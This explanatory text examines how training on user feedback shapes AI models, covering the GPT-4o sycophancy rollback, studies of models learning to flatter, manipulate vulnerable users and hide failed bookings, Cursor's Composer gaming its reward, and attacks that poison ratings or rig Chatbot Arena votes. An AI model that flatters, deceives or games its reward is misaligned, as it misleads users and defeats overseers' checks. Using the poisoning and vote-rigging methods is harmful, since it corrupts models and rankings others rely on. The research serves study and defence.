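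## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: training on users' approval

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. There is no sign that anyone had tried to corrupt these ratings, and users seem to have sincerely preferred answers that agreed with them. Meta's filters, which looked for people who gave BlenderBot 3 false feedback, would therefore have been of little use to OpenAI.

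Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. The update changed GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week.

### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied.

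By Sunday, OpenAI's staff had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation, because they could do this quickly. On Monday they started restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published a short explanation that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitting that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a fuller account on 2 May.

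### Thumbs-up as one reward among several

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal determines which answers earn the most reward overall.

The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

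An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. The main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have 20% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they have 40%, the flattering one wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Every rating can be sincere. A filter that removes users who disagree with the majority would remove nobody, or only the few who preferred the honest answer.

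OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so it is unclear how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

### Why good test results misled OpenAI

Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, which covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. The users who received the new version liked it. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy.

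Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but the figures were favourable, and OpenAI released the update because the trial users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B tests relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the system, so they repeated much of the error in the training. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well both in training and in a test of whether users like it. The expert testers were a more independent check.

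Later press accounts were more critical. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reprints a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in which four OpenAI employees said that trial users of one version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back daily. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management released it anyway.

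OpenAI had written that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The two accounts differ on whether anyone named the problem, but both report that staff had doubts and that users' reactions outweighed those doubts. The Decoder adds that the version OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy, so the rollback removed only the latest increase.

OpenAI promised several changes:

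- It would treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to what expert testers noticed.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release, and would announce even small updates along with their known limitations.
- It would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and let users choose among several default personalities.

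The first change would probably have stopped the April update if OpenAI had already adopted it. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than an immediate thumbs-up because the effects of some bad advice show within weeks, though a person can stay satisfied for years with an adviser who never contradicts them.

### How a small preference changes most answers

Users do not need to like flattery much for training to produce a lot of it. Developers usually limit how far a model can drift from its starting policy by subtracting a penalty from its reward, as DeepMind did in the Playhouse. Training then tries to maximise

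average reward − β × drift

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Drift is the average of ln(new probability ÷ old probability) over the new model's replies, a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the policy that achieves the maximum:

new probability = old probability × e^(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one reply to another cannot improve the result. So reward − β × ln(new probability ÷ old probability) must be the same for every reply, and rearranging this gives the formula.

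If a model gives a flattering reply 10% of the time and an honest one 90% of the time, the odds of flattery are 1 to 9. If users approve of 70% of the flattering replies and 60% of the honest ones, the rewards are 0.70 and 0.60, and training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.10 ÷ β).

| β | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Flattering replies | Users' average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | n/a | 10% | 61% |
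| 0.10 | 2.7 | 23% | 62% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 45% | 65% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 94% | 69% |

With β at 0.02, nearly all replies become flattering, but approval rises by only eight percentage points. A company that watched only the approval rate would see a modest improvement.

The result also depends on how often the model flattered users before training. If it had done so in only 1 of every 1,000 replies, the same training would raise the rate to 0.7% with β at 0.05 and to 13% with β at 0.02. These figures illustrate the mechanism but do not reconstruct the April update, because real training only approximates the formula and OpenAI has not published the approval rates or the penalty it used.

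Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this kind of training makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. Agreement increases exactly when the average of e^(reward ÷ β) is higher for replies that agree than for replies that correct the user, where a smaller β means stronger training. When training is weak, this amounts to comparing average rewards. Stronger training gives more weight to the few replies with the highest rewards.

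Flattery can therefore grow even if users like it less on average. In another invented case, honest replies always earn 0.60, while 90% of flattering replies earn 0.50 and the other 10%, which are especially charming, earn 0.90. Flattery averages 0.54. Gentle training, with β at 1, reduces flattery slightly, from 10% to 9.5% of replies. Stronger training, with β at 0.1, increases it to 21% because the model learns to produce the charming kind. A developer who tried only gentle training would wrongly conclude that training reduces flattery.

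Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement in their experiments, and that this changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting just enough reward from agreement to keep it from increasing. In the table's example, the penalty would be 0.10. It is hard to know when to apply the penalty, because a model should agree with users who are right.

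### Learning which users to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers repeatedly train a model on ratings that users give for bad reasons. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model on those ratings and used the new version in the next round.

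| Setting | What earned a thumbs-up | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool has failed | Not mentioning the failure, which the user can't see | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | A good experience after the user tried it | To leave out the drawbacks |
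| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers got similar results with other models, the largest more than three times the size.

Because most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, Williams and colleagues ran a further test of the therapy setting in which only some of the simulated users responded well to harmful advice. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and gave them harmful advice, while treating the other users properly.

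The drift formula helps explain this, because it applies separately to each situation, and what the model knows about a user is part of the situation. Suppose the vulnerable 2% approve of 90% of harmful replies and 30% of honest ones, while everyone else approves of 10% and 60%. Giving everybody harmful replies would earn 12% approval, compared with 59% for honest ones. A model that can distinguish the groups earns the most approval, 61%, by giving harmful replies to the vulnerable users and honest ones to everyone else. Cobot's separate policies kept one user's taste for roll calls from affecting the rest of the room. In a private conversation, the same separation means that nobody else sees the harmful replies the vulnerable user gets.

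The attempted fixes did not work well. The researchers first mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but even when these made up 75% of it, the model still learned most of the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the fix had worked. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on those tests.

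They then had another language model discard conversations in which the chatbot had behaved badly. Filtering often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to discourage people from travelling. In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot learned from borderline replies that had passed the filter to give plainly harmful ones.

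All the users were programs, and Williams and colleagues describe the simulated feedback in the third setting as unrealistic. They also chose the 2% rather than estimating how many real people would reward such advice. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a small vulnerable group, but not of how large that group is among ChatGPT's users.

### Chai's reward for keeping people talking

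A company can also skip the ratings and reward its chatbot for holding people's attention. Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model to predict whether a user would keep talking after a reply, and whether they would ask for a different reply. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the one the model scored highest.

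Chai did not retrain the chatbot, but just selecting among its replies can change its behaviour a great deal. If 10% of a chatbot's replies are flattering and these always score highest, a user shown the top-scoring of four replies will see a flattering one 34% of the time (1 − 0.9^4). With sixteen replies, this rises to 81%.

The company compared three reward models with a version of the app that had none:

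| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies that users asked to redo | Users who returned on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in 100 people would have returned without a reward model, about 13 did with the best one.

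Of the three reward models, the one that lengthened conversations most brought back the fewest users, so one engagement measure is a poor substitute for another. Irvine and colleagues say in their summary that conversations became up to 70% longer and that this "translates to" over 30% more returning users, but the 30% comes from a version that lengthened conversations by about 17%. The paper also has an X where some of its numbers should be.

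Chai tested the method on its own app and had a commercial interest in the results, since it benefits when people come back. Irvine and colleagues argue that a chatbot meant for entertainment should hold people's attention, and assume that people talk longer because they are enjoying themselves. They did not measure whether users slept less, felt less lonely or were glad afterwards that they had stayed. LIGHT's researchers used a similar measure, the continue rate, only to compare finished models, whereas Chai used its predictions to choose every reply.

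### What users can teach that raters can't

Users know things that a paid rater cannot, such as what they meant by a question and whether the answer solved their problem. They also bring a wider range of problems. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a 2025 study by researchers at Meta and Johns Hopkins University, makes this case and tests two ways of learning from ordinary conversations.

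The researchers used WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. They found that in 26.5% of messages, users tried to improve on an earlier answer and commented on what was wrong or missing. In the first method, a language model rewrote the unsatisfactory answer using the user's comment, and the researchers trained the chatbot to prefer the rewrite. In the second, a program summarised each user's tastes from their past conversations, and a reward model used the summary to rank 64 possible answers.

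Ten people then compared each newly trained chatbot with the original, a version of Llama. They preferred the chatbot trained by the first method in 72.6% of comparisons and the one trained by the second in 74.0%.

In a separate test with an AI judge, the original Llama beat ChatGPT's answers 32.5% of the time. It won 46.3% of the time after training on rewrites made without users' comments, and 52.0% after training on rewrites that used them. This suggests that the comments accounted for about 6 of the 20 percentage points of improvement, and that most of the rest came from having a model try again and training on its better attempts.

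The researchers also had to discard many poor rewrites. Without this filter, the first method raised the same score by only 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 with the filter and the users' summaries. The chatbot learned more from 1,268 users who each had a few conversations than from 10 users who supplied the same amount of data.

In another experiment, simulated users identified the wrong step in a maths solution but didn't correct it. Training the chatbot on the repaired solutions raised its average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. This is a good use of feedback because the user supplies a fact about the answer and the model has to work out the correction.

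Users' comments can still teach sycophancy. If a user wrongly insists that an answer is mistaken, a rewrite that gives in will look like an improvement to anyone who judges it by the user's reaction. The researchers did not test for this. They also trained on a fixed set of old conversations, so the users in those conversations never responded to a chatbot that had learned from their comments.

### Cursor trains on live users

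Cursor does complete that loop. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of the reward for Tab, Cursor's edit-prediction model. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%.

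The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 old suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, getting about as much help as before while ignoring 49 bad suggestions instead of 70. A reward for accepted suggestions with no penalty for rejected ones would have encouraged the model to interrupt constantly.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, has a harder job, and its training went wrong in two ways. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and that Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. If success earns +1, failure earns −1 and the agent has a 20% chance of completing a task, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.6, while an invalid call brings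 no penalty. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The second, subtler problem was that part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question instead. Some questions are useful, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking them, and the share of replies containing edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this while monitoring Composer and changed the reward.

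Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but also harder to hide, because real users want to get their work done and will object. Each hack then serves as a bug report. This argument is convincing for a broken command, which leaves the user with nothing, but much less so for flattery, which users may enjoy and reward.

Cursor has an advantage over a general chatbot because it can check whether people keep the code, while few chatbots can check so easily what came of their advice about a marriage or a job. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These are the company's own figures, and an edit may stay in the code only because nobody has noticed a bug in it. Still, whether an edit stays is a better guide to its quality than the user's first impression.

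### Sycophancy in late 2026

Sycophancy remains common, but it does not seem to be getting worse. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy over time. On average, the models were about as sycophantic as the chatbot in the paper's main experiment, which gave 63% more arguments for what users were already inclined to do than against it.

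That experiment had 1,500 participants and covered 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. People said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to the chatbot before deciding. The conversations brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, though 82% of 249 researchers surveyed had expected the opposite. The chatbot's advice was slanted, but it contained facts and objections that people had not considered.

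When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, this benefit shrank. Participants also found that version less useful and less enjoyable. A company that follows its users' wishes might therefore not keep adding flattery.

Prism Agenda's *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (2026), a Korean blog post, describes a study that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. In experiments with 2,405 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted the AI more and were keener to use it again.

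Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with one designed not to flatter, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual amount of flattery with more. People may prefer some flattery to none but dislike too much of it. A quarrel also differs from an investment decision because the chatbot hears only one side and there may be no facts to show that the user is wrong. Users' approval is probably most misleading in such conversations.

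It also depends on whom developers ask, and how. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human judgements about chatbots' answers. They subtracted how often the preferred answer was the less agreeable one from how often it was the more agreeable one:

| Collection | Who judged | All claims by users | Mistaken claims about morals or relationships |
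|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public comparing chatbots | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers imagining themselves as the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, for a study of differing values | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

People who judged answers on a public website favoured agreement most strongly where it was least appropriate, while the annotators in the third collection slightly preferred answers that corrected the mistaken user. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the judges, because the collections contain different questions and answers and a language model rated how agreeable each answer was. It still suggests that developers could reduce sycophancy by changing how they collect judgements, while still using human feedback.

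They would also have to be careful what they tell the chatbot about its users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before a question designed to invite agreement. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with no further training. OpenAI had offered more personalisation as part of its response to the April update.

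## Rigged votes: how a few accounts can steer a system trained by many

The ratings that helped teach GPT-4o to flatter its users were apparently sincere, but users can also give dishonest ratings. Someone might approve a false answer so that the chatbot gives it to other people, or vote for a model in a public ranking because they own shares in the company that made it. Someone who only rates answers leaves little for others to see, whereas Tay's attackers had to make it say something offensive in public.

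Whether one dishonest user among millions of honest ones can do harm depends on what the honest users are rating and on how the system combines the ratings.

### One user's thumbs-up

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could change a language model for everyone. The user could write prompts and rate the replies, but could not write the replies or otherwise control the training. Such a user can prompt the model so that it sometimes states a falsehood, then approve the replies that contain it and reject the others. Training on these ratings makes the model more likely to state the falsehood. The researchers wanted to know whether this change would carry over to ordinary questions from other people.

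In the main experiments, they trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, on 2,000 ratings. The attacker supplied 200 of them, which would take less than three and a half hours at a minute each. The rest came from a public collection of ordinary ratings. The researchers tried to plant three kinds of change:

| Planted change | How often the model chose it when offered two options |
|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | 5% before training, 51% or 65% after it, depending on the attacker's method |
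| A false headline about the stock market | 34% before, 81% after |
| Code that skips a security check when it connects to a website | 53% after |

The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would have noticed nothing.

The attack worked less well on open questions, the kind most people ask a chatbot. The model wrote the insecure code in 60% of its solutions, but it did not repeat the invented animal or the false headline until the researchers planted far more ratings. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings, the model gave the planted answer only 16% of the time. The model could already write code that skips a security check, and making an existing behavior more common may be easier than teaching a new fact.

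Hillel and colleagues also tried a second training method and called its effect comparable, but they report 11% for it on two-option questions, far below the 51% or 65% for the first method.

The most worrying result is that the number of planted ratings mattered more than their share of the total. With 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. The ordinary ratings were mostly about other things, so they did little to contradict the headline. Planting a falsehood would probably be harder on a subject that many honest users ask about.

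The experiment used models with about 7 billion parameters and trained them directly on the ratings, whereas OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down as one reward signal among several. Companies can also choose which ratings to train on, and may have safeguards that outsiders cannot test. Nobody has shown that 200 ratings would have an effect when mixed with those of all ChatGPT's users. The experiment is good evidence that ratings can change what a small model asserts and how it writes code, but weak evidence that one person could do this to ChatGPT.

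### How many votes move a ranking

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, is a website where anyone can put a question to two AI models and vote for the better answer. It reveals the models' names only after the vote. It ranks the models from these votes using the Bradley–Terry formula, which DeepMind also used to train the Playhouse reward model.

The site hides the names so that people can't simply vote for a favourite. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, got round this with a simple program that recognised a model from the words it used. It was right more than 95% of the time for most models. They then simulated attacks using records of about 1.7 million votes:

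| Change in rank | Rigged votes | Questions the attacker had to ask |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker had to ask about 60 questions for each rigged vote because the favourite rarely came up. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that also rigs votes on the other questions. The formula calculates all the scores together, so a vote can help a model that is not in the contest. Suppose Ash ranks just behind Birch. A vote for a third model over Birch lowers Birch's score, and Ash may overtake it. With 20,000 rigged votes, this method raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker rigged only the favourite's own contests.

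A few votes can matter partly because models next to each other in a ranking have nearly equal scores. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing a few well-chosen votes can change the top of a ranking, even if no fake votes are added.

People can also shift a ranking with honest votes alone. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated users who asked questions only in a language that their favourite model handled unusually well. Adding as many as 10,000 contests in Hungarian to a set of about 100,000 votes raised one model from 33rd to 18th, although each vote reflected a real judgement of the two answers.

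Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of rigged votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. In their data, fewer than 2,000 rigged votes could move many models two or three places. On Arena's main text ranking, which has more than 5 million votes, a similar change might take up to 100,000. Honest votes dilute rigged ones in these rankings because all votes affect the same set of scores. By contrast, most of the honest ratings in Hillel's experiment had nothing to do with the planted claim.

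All these attacks were simulations. In early 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators said they knew of no attempt to rig the real ranking.

### From a ranking to a trained model

A rigged ranking misleads people choosing a model and can also affect how developers train the next one. In its May 2025 leaderboard policy, LMArena (2025) said developers could test unreleased models privately, then receive the scores and up to 20% of the votes. It also offered data to developers who wanted to improve their models. Rigged votes can therefore end up in training data or determine which version a company releases.

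Suppose a company tests two versions with 3,000 votes each, and version A wins 52% of its contests while version B wins 51%. If somebody adds 65 rigged wins for B, its record rises to 1,595 wins out of 3,065, or just over 52%, and the company will release B, the wrong version.

Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that private testing gave some developers an unfair advantage. Arena replied that the bias from testing several versions "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. It also promised to state explicitly that every developer could test more than one version.

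Some developers tune a model to please Chatbot Arena's voters. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta had entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model "customized" to "optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that votes on Chatbot Arena tended to favour answers that agreed with mistaken users. Tuning a model to win these votes can therefore teach it to flatter users, even if nobody cheats. Cheating can affect people who have never visited the site.

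### Why exaggeration pays

Even users who aren't trolls can game a rating by exaggerating an ordinary preference. Suppose five users want a character's talkativeness to be 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If the character uses the average of their reports, honest reports will produce a 4. But the user who wants 6 can get it by reporting 16, since (2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 16) ÷ 5 = 6.

The median, the middle report when all of them are in order, is harder to move:

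| Reports | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 16 | 6 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 16, 16, 16 | 8.9 | 5 |

Under the median, the user who wants 6 can't gain by lying with a single account, because any report above 4 leaves the result at 4 and any report below 4 lowers it. In the last row, however, the same user has opened two fake accounts, and the median moves to 5 because each account counts as a separate person.

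The median also doesn't reflect how far users' choices are from it. If the five users want 2, 2, 2, 9 and 10, the median is 2 and the average is 5. If each user's annoyance is the square of the distance between the result and what they want, the total annoyance is 113 at the median and 68 at the average.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for agents that learn from people's comparisons. In one of its examples, retold here with invented names and details, Ana cares only about jokes and Ben only about facts. The agent can give a mixed reply or one with only jokes, and it picks the reply with the highest total value.

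| Reply | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Total if both are honest | Total if Ana lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes and facts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Jokes only | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If Ana and Ben are both honest, the agent gives the mixed reply and Ana gets 0.5. But Ana can pretend to hate facts as much as she loves jokes, which lowers her reported value for the mixed reply to 0. The agent then tells only jokes, so Ana gets 0.75 and Ben gets nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one strategic rater can make the policy learned by an existing method almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

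A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a strategyproof method for k raters can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, or 1% with 100 raters. They rely on a theorem that if voters may have any preferences, a voting rule that nobody can game must either obey one particular voter or choose between two fixed options.

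One way to share the power is to pick a voter at random and follow that person's vote. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule, known as random dictatorship, as its main example of a strategyproof rule, one under which nobody gains by lying about what they want. Twitch Plays Pokémon's anarchy mode worked in much the same way, one button press at a time. Fake accounts still help under this rule. With three of the seven accounts, the user who wants 6 has a 43% chance of getting it instead of 20%.

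The theorem does not apply to the median here because the talkativeness example restricts users' preferences. Each user has one favourite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it. The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose also relies on restrictions, namely that a rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features, such as jokes and facts, and that the agent can adjust each feature independently.

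The method estimates the weight each rater gives to each feature, then takes the median for each feature. Since these estimates are uncertain, it considers the range of medians that fit the data and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across that range.

A rater can still gain by lying under this method, but not much. If the comparisons cover the agent's possible behaviour well, the maximum gain is roughly proportional to √(d ÷ n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. Four times as many comparisons would halve this maximum.

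The limit on the loss of quality is roughly proportional to

√(d ÷ k) + k × √(d ÷ n)

The upper limit on the loss has two parts. The first comes from using a median instead of an average, and shrinks as the number of raters, k, grows. The second comes from errors in estimating what each rater wants, and grows with k. With ten times as many raters, each would have to make 100 times as many comparisons to keep this second part the same. That requirement suits public chatbots poorly, because most people rate few answers or none. The real loss may be smaller than the limit. The guarantee covers only lies told through a single account, so someone with several accounts could still shift the median.

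### What the defences cost honest users

Fake accounts help an attacker get round medians, lotteries and limits on voting, so it matters how much each account costs. Huang and colleagues estimated that rigging Chatbot Arena would cost about $440 if it had no defences, almost all of it to train the program that recognises models. If each account could ask only 100 questions, moving a model from second to first would also take 450 accounts. A login tied to a phone number would make those accounts more expensive, while most honest users already have a phone. However, these are estimates of the attacker's costs, not measurements of how much rigging would fall. Requiring people to identify themselves will also make some honest users vote differently or leave. In May 2025, LMArena was planning only an optional login, which does little if votes without one still count.

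Ignoring votes on repeated questions might deter attackers more. Huang and colleagues estimate that each new question costs about $2.20 to prepare, so the same 45,000 questions would cost $99,000. Most honest users would never notice this rule, but those who ask common questions would lose their votes on them. LMArena has already removed some of the most frequent questions.

A cap can limit the size or number of ratings. If the talkativeness scale stopped at 10, the user who wants 6 could raise the average only to 4.8. If each account could contribute ten ratings, the attacker in Hillel's main experiments would have needed 20 accounts, though the researchers did not test this defence. LMArena limited daily votes from each internet address, which can also affect people who share a connection at a school or office. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the limit on a typical honest user's activity,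 such as the median, but a limit set at the median would restrict the busier half of honest users. Caps also discard what enthusiasts know. A limit of 20 responses would not have affected most of Cobot's teachers, but it would have restricted User M and User S.

Anomaly detection flags people whose votes differ from everyone else's. In Huang's simulations, it caught attackers who voted at random whenever their favourite did not appear, but missed those who copied the public ranking. Publishing a slightly false ranking exposed the second group but also misled every honest reader. Min and colleagues found that when about a fifth of the votes in one of their attacks looked normal, the attack largely escaped detection and kept most of its effect.

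They also tried discarding individual votes that contradicted a strong expectation about which model would win. Their attacks still gained six or seven places under the strictest version of this filter, compared with nine or ten under the most lenient. The filter would also distort honest results. If one model beats another in 75% of honest votes, removing every upset would make it appear to win every time.

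Anomaly detection can also penalise people who have done nothing wrong. Huang and colleagues set their test to flag 1% of honest users by chance, or 10,000 people on a site with a million voters. People with unusual tastes are at greater risk, as they are with troll filters like those tested on SafetyMix. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a check that requires no extra work from users. It shows them answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to people who choose the better model's answers. This may identify careless raters, but an attacker can pass by voting honestly on everything except the target. Someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style, meanwhile, loses influence.

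Human review has the least evidence behind it. LMArena delayed its rankings so that staff could deal with problems by hand, but its policy includes no figures on how often they found any. Reviewers could check a headline about the stock market against the news, but they would need some expertise to notice a missing security check in code that works. They could also miss planted ratings. If 100 of 10,000 ratings are false and a reviewer reads 100 at random, the reviewer has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none of the false ones. A program that groups similar ratings first would make a repeated claim easier to spot. Staff would still have to read users' conversations, and new versions would have to wait until they finished.
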